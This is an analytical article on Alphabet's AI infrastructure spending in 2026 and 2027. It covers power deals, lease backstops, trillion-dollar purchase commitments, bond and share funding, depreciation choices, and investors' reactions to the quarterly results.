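Electricity is often the slowest part of a data center project to secure. A large site may wait years for a grid connection, and manufacturers of turbines and large transformers have long queues. Alphabet is trying to shorten the wait through Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centers so that both can be ready at the same time. When Alphabet announced the deal in December 2025, it said the aim was to bring more data centers and generation online faster. The two companies were already building a joint site in Haskell County, Texas.

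Owning power plants also moves some of Alphabet's electricity costs into capex. Google pays a utility for electricity every month as a running cost, but when it builds a plant, it records most of the cost at the start as capex. Some of the $5 billion that Intersect added to the 2026 guidance may therefore replace electricity bills that Alphabet would have paid later. If Alphabet builds more plants in 2027, the same will be true of part of that year's increase.

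Alphabet also supports power companies that it doesn't own. A developer that will supply a Google data center in a few years must order the heavy equipment now, and the manufacturer wants assurance that it will be paid. Alphabet guarantees the order, and if it has to pay, it may receive some of the assets. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Alphabet's annual accounts, puts its maximum exposure at $5.7 billion at the end of 2025. Sean puts the guarantees at $22.8 billion at the end of September, mainly for power equipment. They aren't capex unless Alphabet ends up buying the equipment, but a fourfold rise in nine months is good evidence that it is preparing for far more capacity than it runs today.

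### More money or more computing?

A 50% larger budget may not buy 50% more computing, because memory makers have raised prices steeply as AI orders exceeded what they could produce. Alphabet doesn't publish how many chips or servers it buys, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the increase is due to higher prices and how much to more equipment, but they can calculate how much prices would have to rise to explain the increase.

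If Alphabet bought the same quantities in 2027 as in the illustrative 2026 split of $120 billion for servers and $80 billion for buildings and networks, server prices alone could raise the total to $300 billion only if the servers cost $220 billion, or 83% more. If memory made up a quarter of the original server bill and no other prices rose, memory prices would have to more than quadruple. Doubling them would add $30 billion, or 30% of the increase. Memory's share is an assumption, and it varies a good deal among AI servers. The arithmetic suggests that higher prices could explain a substantial minority of a rise to $300 billion, but that only extraordinary inflation could explain most of it.

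If capex rose only to $260 billion, the same doubling of memory prices would account for half of the rise. Alphabet could then keep its promise of a significant increase while adding much less capacity than the rise in spending suggests.

Alphabet's own explanations for this year's revisions suggest that it is buying more capacity rather than just paying higher prices. It attributed the April increase to Intersect and the July increase to capacity arriving faster, and did not blame component prices for either. Alphabet has some interest in describing higher spending as growth, so this is weaker evidence than a count of chips would be. But the growth in leases and power guarantees supports the company's account, because a company paying more for the same servers would not need more data center space and electricity.

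Better chips counteract higher prices. If the 8i delivers 80% more performance per dollar and the cost of the new machines then rises by 20%, each dollar would still buy 50% more computing than before (1.8 divided by 1.2). A 2027 budget that bought fewer servers than planned could therefore still bring a large increase in computing. Software also helps. Pichai said in April that Google had cut the cost of its core AI responses in Search by more than 30% since moving them to the Gemini 3 model, through improvements in hardware and engineering.

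### Chips for sale and halls for rent

Google used to offer TPUs only through its cloud. In April Pichai said it would begin delivering them to a select group of customers' own data centers, and he named trading firms and leading AI laboratories as examples of buyers. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how Google would price the chips, given how much it can earn by keeping them and selling cloud services. Pichai answered that Google looks at the return on each arrangement, and that larger production runs bring economies of scale to the TPUs it keeps.

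Alphabet is short of computing but still sells its chips to customers who supply their own buildings and electricity. This gets around Alphabet's shortage of powered data centers, without which the chips are useless, but it increases competition for TSMC's output and for memory.

Ashkenazi expected only a small part of the revenue from these agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. By the third quarter, TPU systems were already "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth" at Google Cloud, according to the results Rijo quotes. Pichai spoke then of strong demand from a wide range of customers, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). The article links to other ServerNews reports that Oracle would offer TPUs in its cloud and that OpenAI planned to buy them to depend less on Nvidia.

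Inventory, which includes the TPUs Alphabet intends to sell, rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo notes that Alphabet's release did not explain the increase. TPUs awaiting sale are the most likely cause, because Alphabet had told investors to expect large deliveries in 2027 and none of its other hardware businesses is growing nearly as fast. The build-up reduced operating cash flow by $11.0 billion. If Google had kept the hardware for its own use, its capex for the nine months would have been about 8% higher and its free cash flow would have been the same. As TPU sales grow, comparing capex alone across years will miss more of Google's chip buying.

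Leased data centers don't count as capex either, like the computing that Google rents from other cloud providers. A finance lease resembles buying a building on installments. The asset goes onto the balance sheet, but the repayments are reported with the company's borrowing, not as purchases of property and equipment. Rent on an ordinary lease reduces operating cash flow. At the end of September, Alphabet had signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure, up from $58.5 billion at the end of 2025. The leases start between 2026 and 2031 and last from one to 26 years. Alphabet would still have to fill many of the leased data centers with servers, which would count as capex.

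Alphabet has also begun to guarantee other companies' leases. Many businesses that want AI data centers are young or losing money, and lenders won't finance a building if they doubt that the tenant can pay the rent for ten years or more. Alphabet therefore signs a "backstop", a promise to cover the rent if the tenant defaults. It can then use the space or sublet it. Sean reports that signed backstops rose from $16.9 billion to $48.0 billion in nine months. Alphabet had agreed to provide another $27.7 billion, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, a computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone in which Alphabet holds a minority stake. The backstops will cost Alphabet nothing if all the tenants pay, but if AI demand collapses, it could be left with their data centers when it has least use for them.

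### The trillion dollars of commitments

The largest number in the third-quarter filing is the $1.08 trillion of commitments that Rijo reports, which combines several kinds of promise. The details below come from his account and from Sean's *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (2026).

| Promise at 30 September 2026 | Amount | When Alphabet pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase contracts with more than a year to run | $802.1 billion | Supply agreements run to 2032, with most payments by 2031; energy contracts run to 2054 |
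| Other purchases, mainly open orders | $122.3 billion | Probably within a year |
| Leases not yet begun | $130.5 billion | From 2026 to 2031 onward, over terms of up to 26 years |
| Backstops, signed and promised | $75.7 billion | Only if tenants default |
| Guarantees, mainly for power equipment | $22.8 billion | Only if Alphabet has to honor them |

The two kinds of purchase and the leases add up to about $1.05 trillion, and the whole table to $1.15 trillion. Adding either the $22.8 billion of guarantees or the $27.7 billion of backstops not yet signed to the purchases and leases would give Rijo's $1.08 trillion. The difference hardly matters for 2027, because the purchase contracts, at $924.4 billion, make up most of each total.

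Alphabet signed most of its purchase commitments in the first half of 2026. They stood at $149.1 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of June they had reached $811 billion, according to Chang (2026) in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*. 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元* reports that nearly $500 billion of that came in three months. The contracts cover chips, data centers, power, inventory and licenses for content such as video. The supply agreements reserve factory capacity to make components for Google's own infrastructure and for the hardware it sells.

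Only $213.4 billion of the $924.4 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September. If Alphabet spends $68 billion on capex in the last quarter of 2026 and $75 billion in each of the next three quarters, its capex for those twelve months will be $293 billion. The contracts falling due would cover less than 73% of that, because some of them pay for electricity, content, and chips that Alphabet will sell. The filing is therefore consistent with a $300 billion budget for 2027 but doesn't confirm one. It does make a sharp cut in 2027 look difficult, since Alphabet has already committed to so much spending.

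The newest contracts mostly secure supply for late 2027 and beyond. Between June and September the total grew by $113 billion, but the part due within twelve months grew only from $200.7 billion to $213.4 billion. If all the remaining $711 billion came due by the end of 2031, it would average about $167 billion a year, less than the amount due in the next twelve months. Alphabet will surely sign more contracts before then, so this average doesn't mean capital spending will fall, but the trillion-dollar headline figure doesn't by itself mean spending will keep rising after 2027.

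The total also partly reflects how Alphabet counts. When a long-term contract allows the price or volume to vary, Sean explains, Alphabet counts the maximum the contract permits, so it may end up paying less. Energy contracts are harder to get out of because they generally require a minimum payment whether or not Google uses the power, and ending one early brings a substantial fee. Alphabet leaves out power deals with no fixed or minimum commitment, although it will pay for any electricity it takes under them.

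As Alphabet pays for the servers it has ordered, the amount moves from its commitments to its capex. Adding the two figures to find Alphabet's AI spending would therefore count many of the same servers twice over time.

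## How will Alphabet pay for it?

Alphabet's free cash flow fell from $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to negative $5.9 billion in the second and negative $9.1 billion in the third, when capex was 121% of operating cash flow. The deficit over the nine months was only $4.8 billion. But if 2027 capex comes near $300 billion, Alphabet will probably need $100 billion or more from lenders, new shareholders or its own savings.

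### Why the third quarter fell so far short

Analysts had expected a third-quarter deficit of only $2.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Capex wasn't the surprise, since it came in below forecasts. More of the shortfall came from working capital, the money tied up in inventory, customers' unpaid bills and advance payments, less what Alphabet itself owes. Rijo's figures allow a comparison with the year before:

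| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash from operations before working capital | $44.6 billion | $59.7 billion | +$15.1 billion |
| Working capital | +$3.8 billion | −$17.4 billion | −$21.2 billion |
| Capex | −$24.0 billion | −$51.4 billion | −$27.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $24.5 billion | −$9.1 billion | −$33.5 billion |

Capex reduced free cash flow more than working capital did, but without the change in working capital, free cash flow would have been positive $8.4 billion. That offers limited reassurance, because the $63–73 billion of capex due in the fourth quarter is more than the $59.7 billion in the first row.

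Some of the cash outflow won't recur. In July Alphabet paid $5.2 billion, including interest, for a European Union fine over its Android phone software, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to June. Without that payment the third-quarter deficit would have been about $3.9 billion. Another $3.5 billion of the working-capital swing involved no cash. In the third quarter of 2025 Alphabet charged a different EU fine against its profit but did not pay it, which reduced that year's profit and improved its working-capital figure.

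Alphabet should recover the $3.2 billion it put into inventory when customers pay for their TPUs. Unpaid customer bills tied up another $3.9 billion and will probably keep growing with cloud sales. The largest item, $7.8 billion, is "other assets", which can include advance payments to suppliers. If that is where the money went, Alphabet may make more of these payments.

Alphabet's capital spending will also include payments for property and equipment it has already received. At the end of June, it had yet to pay for $29.1 billion of the property and equipment on its books, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

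### The money raised in 2026

Alphabet has raised about $149 billion from outside investors in 2026, roughly $87 billion of it in bonds and $62 billion in shares:

| Date | Source | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half | Bonds in six currencies | $51.8 billion |
| 4 June | New shares sold to the public | $20.5 billion |
| 4 June | New shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | $10.0 billion |
| 5 June | Preferred shares that convert in 2029 | $19.0 billion |
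| Third quarter | Bonds, including $25 billion in August | $28.7 billion |
| Third quarter | New shares | $12.4 billion |
| 2 November | Euro bonds | $6.7 billion |

The borrowing began in February with $20 billion of dollar bonds. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026) reported that Alphabet had expected to sell $15 billion but raised the amount after heavy demand. Interest rates ranged from 3.7% on bonds due in 2029 to 5.75% on those due in 2066, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering*. Alphabet then borrowed in sterling, Swiss francs, euros, Canadian dollars and yen. One of the sterling bonds pays 6.125% a year until 2126.

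Alphabet had to pay higher yields when it sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in August, even though the sale drew about $115 billion of orders, reports Dina (2026) in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*. The company also said it would now sell bonds in the US market twice a year. Outlook Business' *Alphabet is seeking to raise up to $25 billion* put the initial offer at up to 0.4 percentage points above the yield on Alphabet's existing debt. Paying that premium on the whole sale would have cost $100 million a year, which is less than a day's revenue. The premium is more useful as a sign of how lenders felt two weeks after Alphabet raised its guidance in July.

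The November sale was smaller. *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) reports orders of more than €17 billion for €6 billion of bonds. The dollar sign in that headline is a mistake; *Alphabet Launches EUR6 Bln Bond Sale Amid AI Spending Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) gives the dollar value as $6.7 billion. Orders were 2.8 times the amount on offer, compared with 4.6 times in August. Investors may have become less enthusiastic, though the euro market is smaller and the two sales aren't closely comparable.

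Alphabet's cash flow statement shows $49.6 billion from share sales, although Gerut writes that the company "raised $84.8 billion in equity in June". Gerut's figure most likely includes a program that lets Alphabet gradually sell up to $40 billion of shares on the market. Alphabet had sold no shares through the program by the end of June, but the $12.4 billion it raised in the third quarter probably came from it. The program is mainly meant to cover the tax Alphabet pays when employees receive their shares. That tax made up most of a $12.1 billion outflow in the first half.

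Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett built, bought its $10 billion of shares privately, at roughly the price the public paid. The purchase was a useful endorsement, but the money would cover about 18 days of capital spending at the third quarter's rate.

The preferred shares pay 6.25% a year until May 2029, when they turn into ordinary shares. For each $1,000, a holder of one series will get between 2.252 and 2.816 Class A shares, with fewer if the share price has risen. Alphabet pays more than it would on most of its bonds but never has to repay the money.

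Alphabet has also stopped buying back shares. It spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026, though it still has board authorization to buy $69.5 billion. The timing benefited long-standing shareholders, because Alphabet bought those shares in 2025 at an average of about $174 and sold new ones in June 2026 at $352–355. The ordinary shares sold in June, including those sold to Berkshire, added only about 0.7% to the number outstanding.

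In the third quarter, cash from operations covered more than four-fifths of Alphabet's capital spending, and lenders supplied more than twice as much new money as shareholders did. After the October results, the independent analyst Luke Lango wrote that Alphabet was "funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash", which is mostly wrong for that quarter.

Alphabet raised far more than it needed to cover negative free cash flow, partly because it also made large acquisitions and investments. In the first half it spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mainly the cybersecurity company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes and other investments that don't trade on a market. It put about $35 billion into cash and securities, which it can use for later capex.

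### Debt, savings and credit ratings

Alphabet's long-term debt was less than $11 billion in early 2025, according to Fintool, a financial research service. By June 2026 it was $98.2 billion, and bonds issued in the third quarter raised it to roughly $125 billion. 凤凰网 reports that the total at the end of September was 479% higher than a year earlier. The November bond sale has since raised it above $130 billion.

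Against this, Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. The total had nearly doubled in six months, and about $80 billion of the increase did not come from buying securities. Most of that $80 billion is probably Alphabet's stake in the rocket company SpaceX, which produced much of Alphabet's investment gains in the period. Listed shares count as marketable securities, but their price can fall, and selling a large stake quickly would push it down. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on equity investments in the third quarter. Without the $80 billion, Alphabet still had about $160 billion at the end of June, comfortably more than it owed.

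Credit ratings measure how likely a borrower is to repay. In February S&P affirmed Alphabet at AA+, its second-highest grade, with a stable outlook. Fintool quotes S&P as saying that Alphabet could add more than $200 billion of net debt (debt minus cash) before S&P would consider a downgrade. At that point, net debt would equal one year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax and depreciation), with S&P's own adjustments to both figures. Moody's rated Alphabet Aa2, which is one step lower than AA+, although Fintool calls the two ratings equivalent.

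When Moody's affirmed the same rating in April 2025, it cited Alphabet's dominant positions in search, video, phone software and advertising, its roughly $95 billion in cash, and its low debt, according to Investing.com's *Moody’s affirms Alphabet’s Aa2 rating, citing strong financial footing* (2025). Alphabet still dominates those businesses and has more cash now, but its debt is no longer low by its own standards.

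S&P has become more openly uneasy about the biggest data-center companies. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) describes a report in which the agency complained that these companies don't quantify their returns on AI, even though those returns are critical to its ratings. S&P assumes that the investments will work out, but sets limits on debt and similar commitments, such as leases and power contracts. Alphabet's data-center leases therefore leave it less room under those limits than its bonds alone suggest.

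At the end of October S&P put Meta's AA− rating on a negative outlook, which means it may cut the rating within two years. S&P expected Meta's debt to exceed one year's earnings in 2027 and thought Meta had fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). S&P is less likely to do the same to Alphabet, which has a higher rating and can rent computing to cloud customers, but it is willing to act before a company is short of money.

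Unlike borrowing, selling shares adds to Alphabet's cash without adding to its debt, so it leaves the company with more room under S&P's limit. This may be why Alphabet sold so much stock in June even though it could still borrow easily.

### A cash budget for 2027

Operating cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If it grows at that rate for the full year, it will reach about $186 billion. The table uses two assumed growth rates for 2027, 13% again and 25%, the rate at which revenue grew in the third quarter. The capex figures are the low end, best guess and high end of the 2027 range estimated earlier.

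| Operating cash flow in 2027 | Capex of $260 billion | Capex of $300 billion | Capex of $330 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $210 billion (+13%) | −$50 billion | −$90 billion | −$120 billion |
| $233 billion (+25%) | −$27 billion | −$67 billion | −$97 billion |

Free cash flow is negative in every case. Operating cash flow would have to grow 61% in a year to cover $300 billion of capex.

Alphabet also pays about $12 billion a year in dividends, including those on the new preferred shares, and about $24 billion a year, at the pace of early 2026, in payments connected with employees' shares. With these included, it would need $63–156 billion from outside funding or savings, or $103–126 billion if capex were $300 billion. These figures exclude acquisitions, new investments and maturing debt.

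The starting figure of $186 billion in operating cash flow for 2026 may be too high, because reaching it requires $59 billion in the fourth quarter, after $42 billion in the third. But the TPUs now in inventory should bring in cash in 2027, and since 2025 US tax law has let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment as soon as they start using it. At the federal rate of 21%, every $10 billion of qualifying servers can postpone up to $2.1 billion of tax. A year ago, Alphabet credited "recent tax changes" with helping its cash flow, according to The Motley Fool's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

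Alphabet can very probably raise these sums. Even the highest, $156 billion, is close to what the company raised in the first eleven months of 2026, and it could draw on savings if raising money became harder. The interest is also manageable. Borrowing $126 billion at 5% would cost $6.3 billion a year, compared with operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter alone.

Several such years in a row would be harder to finance. Two financed entirely by debt would add about $250 billion of net debt, more than the minimum room S&P described in February. Higher earnings would raise the limit, and Alphabet could sell more shares or trim its plans. A one-step downgrade would raise its borrowing costs slightly but would not stop it from borrowing. Alphabet's finances therefore limit how long it can keep raising capex more than how much it can spend in 2027.

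### When the cost reaches profit

Alphabet's annual report gives servers a useful life of six years and buildings between seven and 25. At six years, the $120 billion of servers in the illustrative 2026 budget would add $20 billion a year to depreciation:

$120 billion ÷ 6 years = $20 billion a year, or $5 billion a quarter

Servers bought in one year would add about 60% to the third quarter's $8.4 billion of depreciation. The increase is so large because the existing fleet is small compared with a year's purchases. The servers and networking equipment in use at the end of June originally cost about $148 billion.

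Depreciation on the $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of September will begin only as they start running. It would then add perhaps $14–17 billion a year to expenses, assuming that servers make up 40–60% of the assets and that the buildings last 20 years. Alphabet has already spent nearly all of the $145.3 billion, so the expense will come even if it cuts its 2027 budget. Some interest expense is also delayed, because Alphabet adds interest on its borrowing to a data center's cost during construction. It added $628 million this way in the first half of 2026.

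If Alphabet buys $180 billion of servers in 2027 on top of its 2026 purchases, depreciation on the two years' servers will total $50 billion a year, assuming they last six years. If they last four, it would be $75 billion a year. The $25 billion difference is about 15% of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating income.

The choice of six years is contentious. Alphabet used four until 2023, and the change reduced that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the large AI spenders of inflating their profits by overstating how long their equipment will last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon had already cut the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

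Google can reasonably reply that its old chips remain useful. Amin Vahdat, who runs its AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that TPUs seven and eight years old were still fully in use. This is good evidence that the chips keep working and are in demand, but companies will use almost any working chip during a shortage. Google might still replace working machines once computing is plentiful, or when new chips could do far more with the same power.

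If that happened, Alphabet would raise its future depreciation expense rather than restate past profits. Suppose it decided after two years that the $120 billion of servers would last four years in total. It would already have recorded $40 billion of depreciation, so it would spread the remaining $80 billion over two years, doubling the yearly expense from $20 billion to $40 billion. If the servers' earning power collapsed, it might have to write off much of that $80 billion at once. Neither charge would require cash, because Alphabet would already have paid for the servers. It would, however, need cash to replace them two years early, while it was still repaying the bonds that had helped to buy them.

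## How did investors and analysts react?

Alphabet's shares jumped after Ashkenazi first said that capex would increase significantly in 2027, did not move noticeably when Porat later said the same, and had the worst day in their history after Ashkenazi said it for the third time. Alphabet's wording hardly changed, so most of the difference in reaction must come from what else investors learned on those dates.

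| Statement | 2026 guidance | Other news | Shares in the next session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 April | Raised by $5 billion | Cloud backlog nearly doubled; free cash flow positive | Up, probably by about 9% |
| 22 July | Raised by $15 billion | Revenue above estimates; first negative free cash flow | Down more than 6% |
| 12 October | Unchanged | None | No visible reaction |
| 28 October | Unchanged | Revenue, advertising and earnings below estimates; free cash flow more negative | Down 12.6% |

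The prices below are for Alphabet's Class A shares, which carry votes, unless marked otherwise. Its other listed shares, Class C, have no votes and usually trade within about 1% of the Class A price.

### Why April went better than July

The shares closed at $384.80 on 30 April, the highest close of the year to that point, according to the price table *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2026*. A summary on Google from shortly before that session puts the highest price of the Class C shares in the previous year at $353.40. The 9% gap between the two figures roughly indicates how much the shares jumped after the results. The shares went on to reach a record close of $402.38 on 13 May, according to *Alphabet - 15 Year Stock Price History*.

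In July, by contrast, the shares fell even though the business had done well. Kataria reports that revenue beat analysts' estimates by 2.2%, Google Cloud's revenue by 10% and Google Cloud's operating profit by 26%. Most of the bad news concerned the cost of expansion. The midpoint of the new capex range was more than 6% above analysts' expectations. The 34% operating margin was below estimates, and Alphabet warned that rented computing would reduce margins again in the third quarter.

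Neither move seems to have been caused by the wider market. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by no more than 1.2% on any day between the start of August and 22 October, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026).

Investors had several reasons to take April's increase more calmly than July's. It raised the midpoint of the spending range by 2.8%, compared with 8.1% in July, and Alphabet attributed it to the Intersect purchase. The cloud backlog had also nearly doubled, and free cash flow was still positive. By July, free cash flow was no longer positive, and Alphabet had no new order figure as striking as April's.

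Investors' mood may also have affected their reaction. The shares had started April below $300 and had risen a long way before the results came out, so investors were inclined to interpret them favorably.

Of the four, July is the best evidence that investors were valuing Alphabet lower because of its spending, since that day's sales figures would normally have pushed the shares up. But on the same call Alphabet also warned of tougher comparisons for Search revenue and of losses from currency movements, which may have lowered the share price too. Both issues came up again in October.

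### Nothing measurable after Porat spoke

*Fortune* published Lake's article at 9:20 p.m. New York time on 12 October, after the stock market had closed, so most investors could first act on Porat's remarks the next day. On 13 October the S&P 500 fell 0.02% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 0.15%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end lower amid chip selloff* (2026) attributed the day's moves to chip makers and banks and didn't mention Alphabet. Communication services, the part of the S&P 500 that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 0.88%, so Alphabet probably didn't fall much.

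The share price also changed little over a longer period spanning the interview. The Class C shares closed at $340.35 on 2 October (Ryder, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Stock Jumps 1%*) and at $340.16 on 19 October (Walen, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Stock Falls 1.1%*), a drop of 19 cents.

On 14 October the S&P 500 fell 1.1% and the Nasdaq 1.9% after a report of faster inflation, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). Swings of that size would hide a half-percent response to Porat's statement, so a small reaction is still possible. But if investors already knew what she told them, one would expect no response.

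The shares fell in the following week. By 22 October the Class C price was $320.76, according to Bannon (2026) in *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Stock Falls 1.1%*, nearly 6% lower than three sessions before. Porat's remarks were ten days old by then and probably did not cause the decline. AI stocks were falling around the world, and the Nasdaq lost 2.6% on 22 October. The decline matters because it shows that investors were already nervous about AI companies when Alphabet reported its results.

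### What fell short in October

Alphabet missed analysts' estimates for both revenue and earnings for the first time since the fourth quarter of 2022, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss*. Some estimates here are ranges because different services average forecasts from different sets of analysts.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Analysts expected | Alphabet reported |
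| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $127.9–128.0 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Advertising revenue | $83.4 billion | $82.0 billion |
| Google Cloud revenue | $28.8–29.6 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Earnings per share | $3.00–3.02 | $2.12 |
| Free cash flow | −$2.7 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Alphabet's revenue was only about 0.3% below analysts' average forecast. It exceeded the $126.9 billion they had forecast for the quarter after the July results, but they had raised that forecast by about $1 billion before October.

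Advertising revenue was a more serious disappointment, coming in 1.7% below the Reuters estimate cited by EconoTimes. Strong cloud revenue offset most of the shortfall in the total. Search revenue grew 12% from a year earlier, down from 17% in the second quarter, although Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said currency movements were the largest reason for the slowdown. He also cited differences between advertisers' industries and lower revenue from AI Mode, the version of Search that answers in conversation. Queries there are on average three times longer than traditional ones, and many come from people still exploring a subject and not ready to buy. Schindler said most AI Mode queries are additional to ordinary searches and should create more opportunities for advertising over time, according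 to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). If he is right about currency, much of the slowdown has little to do with AI. But Google didn't say how much AI Mode had reduced its revenue, which was what investors most wanted to know, so they had to estimate it themselves.

Earnings per share looked terrible mainly because of an $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's shareholdings, which the company attributed to its stake in SpaceX. The loss can be taken out with a little arithmetic, using the US federal tax rate of 21% and about 12.3 billion shares:

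$8.7 billion × 0.79 ÷ 12.3 billion shares ≈ $0.55 a share

Adding that back gives $2.67, the figure Kiplinger reports. Kiplinger's comparison with a year earlier, which shows a 7% fall, is unfair because the earlier figure of $2.87 includes a $10.7 billion gain on shareholdings, reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Without that gain, the 2025 figure would have been about $2.17, and earnings per share would have risen 23%. Also excluding the EU fine that lowered earnings in the 2025 quarter reduces the rise to around 10%.

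Even $2.67 is 33 cents a share below the estimate, a gap of about $4 billion in after-tax profit. The $0.4 billion revenue shortfall is too small to explain it. Either costs were higher than analysts had forecast, or some analysts had assumed further gains on shareholdings.

The paper loss probably had little effect on the share price. Alphabet reported second-quarter earnings of $9.11 a share, but its operating profit after tax would have produced only about $2.60. Almost all the rest must have come from investment gains, and investors sold the shares anyway. Since they disregarded those gains in July, they are unlikely to have sold in October because some of the gains reversed.

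Google Cloud's revenue grew 103%, beating analysts' published estimates by more than $1 billion. But large investors had hoped for growth of more than 115%, according to a note by Bernstein's Mark Shmulik quoted in Morningstar's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). Growth of 115% would have meant revenue of about $32.5 billion, almost $2 billion more than Google Cloud reported.

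### Was it a verdict on 2027?

Alphabet's shares closed at $283.82 on 29 October, down from about $325, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). The company's market value fell from $3.97 trillion to $3.46 trillion. The S&P 500 lost 0.3% and the Nasdaq 1.4%, and Alphabet accounted for a good part of both declines. Four in five S&P 500 companies rose that day, and the index would have gained without Alphabet, according to the Associated Press report *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), published in Fortune.

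Alphabet told investors almost nothing new about its spending plans. It kept the 2026 range and its wording on 2027, and third-quarter capex was below forecasts. Many headlines still presented the fall as a judgment on AI spending. A typical one was The National's for a Bloomberg report, *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet's record plunge revives AI fears* (2026). Analysts had been using the figure of $300 billion for 2027 since the summer, though the evening reports of it could have alarmed some readers.

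A single year's budget also does not easily explain the size of the loss. Alphabet lost about $510 billion of market value, and its 2027 capex may come to about $300 billion. Even if investors had gone from expecting none of that money to be wasted to expecting all of it to be wasted between Wednesday and Thursday, that would explain less than three-fifths of the fall. They must have changed their minds about something longer-lasting, such as the growth of Search or the return on many years of investment.

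The loss on shareholdings and the unexpected part of the quarter's negative free cash flow add up to about $15 billion, or 3% of the lost market value, so they can't directly account for the fall either. Shortfalls like these move a share price when investors take them as a sign of results in later years.

General worries about AI and borrowing costs were part of the background. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5.3% earlier in October, its highest since 2002, which makes borrowing for data centers more expensive. But the yield fell from 5.05% to 4.94% on 29 October, which should have helped slightly. Investors also do not seem to have turned against AI spending in general. During the session Meta was up 2.7%, while Microsoft and Amazon were down by much less than Alphabet, according to FinancialContent's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) shares are sliding today* (2026). Some other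 technology shares fell sharply, including the chip company Marvell, which dropped 13%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026).

The planned 2027 increase in spending probably made the reaction to weak advertising worse, though there is no way to tell from one day's price how much worse. Search advertising is Alphabet's main source of profit, and that profit has to fund the data centers until they cover their own costs. When Search slows, the same capex plan becomes riskier.

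### What analysts said

Ryan Lee, senior vice president of product and strategy at the fund company Direxion, came closest to asking for restraint. In a note on 28 October he called the results a "bad combination" and wrote that "the continued cash burn gets harder to justify" unless Alphabet earns money from AI or its core business grows enough to compensate. His argument would be much weaker if Search growth sped up again.

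Other commentators that evening were more concerned with Search than with the budget. Shmulik found far more negatives than positives in his first reading and called the slowdown a "material deceleration". He said investors were asking why growth in queries was no longer helping revenue as much as before. Nick Jones of the bank BNP Paribas thought the results had probably revived fears that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Muse agent were taking business from Google. Investors worry especially about shopping, because an AI agent that browses for a customer doesn't look at advertisements. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told the Associated Press that investors had wanted Search growth to accelerate.

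Ygal Arounian of the investment firm Wedbush agreed that the Search slowdown outweighed everything else in the results, but he was more optimistic about the company. He rated the shares Outperform, Wedbush's equivalent of "buy", and argued that Alphabet was "well positioned" and would be a winner as AI changes advertising. His comments, as quoted by Kiplinger, support the company more than the capex plan. He expects Google to adapt, which would make the investment worthwhile, but he doesn't say how much Alphabet should spend.

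Analysts' forecast changes in July provide a stronger case for the spending. According to Kataria's figures, they raised their estimates of 2026 capex by 7.5%, Google Cloud's 2026 revenue by 9.3% and its operating income by 15.5%. On average, then, they expected customers to start paying for the extra capacity quickly. Third-quarter results supported their forecasts for cloud revenue. On the October call, Pichai responded to impatience by saying that investors should see the spending as "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise".

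Several well-known Wall Street analysts lowered their price targets after the results, citing weaker Search growth and high AI costs, according to the German report *Alphabet im Fokus* (2026). A price target is an analyst's estimate of a share's future price, usually a year ahead. Analysts often cut targets after a steep fall just because the old ones look unrealistic, so a lower target is weaker evidence than a lower rating that they have changed their view of the company.

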